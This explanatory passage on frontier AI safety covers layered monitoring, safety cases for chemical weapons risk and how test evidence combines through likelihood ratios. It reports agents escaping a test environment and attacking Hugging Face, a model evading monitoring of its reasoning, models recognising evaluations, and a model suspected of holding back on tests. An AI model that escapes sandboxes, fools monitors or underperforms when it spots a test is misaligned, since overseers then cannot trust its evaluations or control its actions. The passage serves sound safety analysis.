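Monitoring works better against an attacker who needs many answers than against one who needs a single answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a four-layer system in which monitoring and other controls back up the model's own alignment. After its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring and concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

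Stronger models can weaken several layers at once. In the November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and OpenAI had to adjust its refusals after its resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A developer who assumed the previous model's failure rate for each layer would underestimate all of them.

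### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out how such evidence supports a decision. It starts with a claim about a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. For chemical weapons, part of a safety case might look like this.

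| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't design a new weapon | ability tests, work with experts | the testers didn't draw out its full ability |
| Its safeguards block most help with known weapons | attack campaigns, separate tests of each layer | attackers use a method nobody tested |
| Monitoring stops people who persist | staged attempts hidden in ordinary traffic | a disguise that fools the filter also fools the monitor |
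| What gets through adds little danger | uplift trials | the trial used a weaker model |

A clean benchmark is only a small part of the evidence for the second row.

If the pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an acceptable model always passes three tests, while an unsafe one has a 1 in 10 chance of passing an ability test, a 1 in 9 chance of surviving an attack campaign and a 1 in 3 chance of passing an uplift trial. The unsafe model would have a 1 in 270 chance of passing all three, so three passes would be 270 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one.

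A shared weakness can remove most of that. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an unsafe model recognises all three tests and hides the fault every time. Its chance of passing is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/270 = 10.3%,

and the evidence favours the acceptable model by only 9.7 to 1. More tests with the same weakness could never push the figure past 10 to 1. To reach the thousandfold shift in the chemical weapons example, the developer would have to show that the chance of such a shared failure is below 1 in 1,000.

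Nobody has shown that current models behave the same in tests as in real use, and there are signs that they may not. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outside evaluators also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. According to thezvi, one group found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. He suspects that it held back because it recognised the tests. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills, but anyone citing the weak results in a safety case would have to rule out his explanation.

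Tests can share weaknesses other than being recognisable to the model. Three tests might use the same judge, the same list of known attacks or the same mistaken idea of who the attacker will be. Kaur suggests calculating the most each kind of evidence could shift the odds, so that a reader could reject any safety case that claims more confidence than its evidence can support. She has worked this out only for clean test results, and she leaves open how to combine the limits for different kinds of evidence. Until someone solves that problem, a developer can at least list the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share, and give the most weight to evidence that would still hold if one of those assumptions were false.
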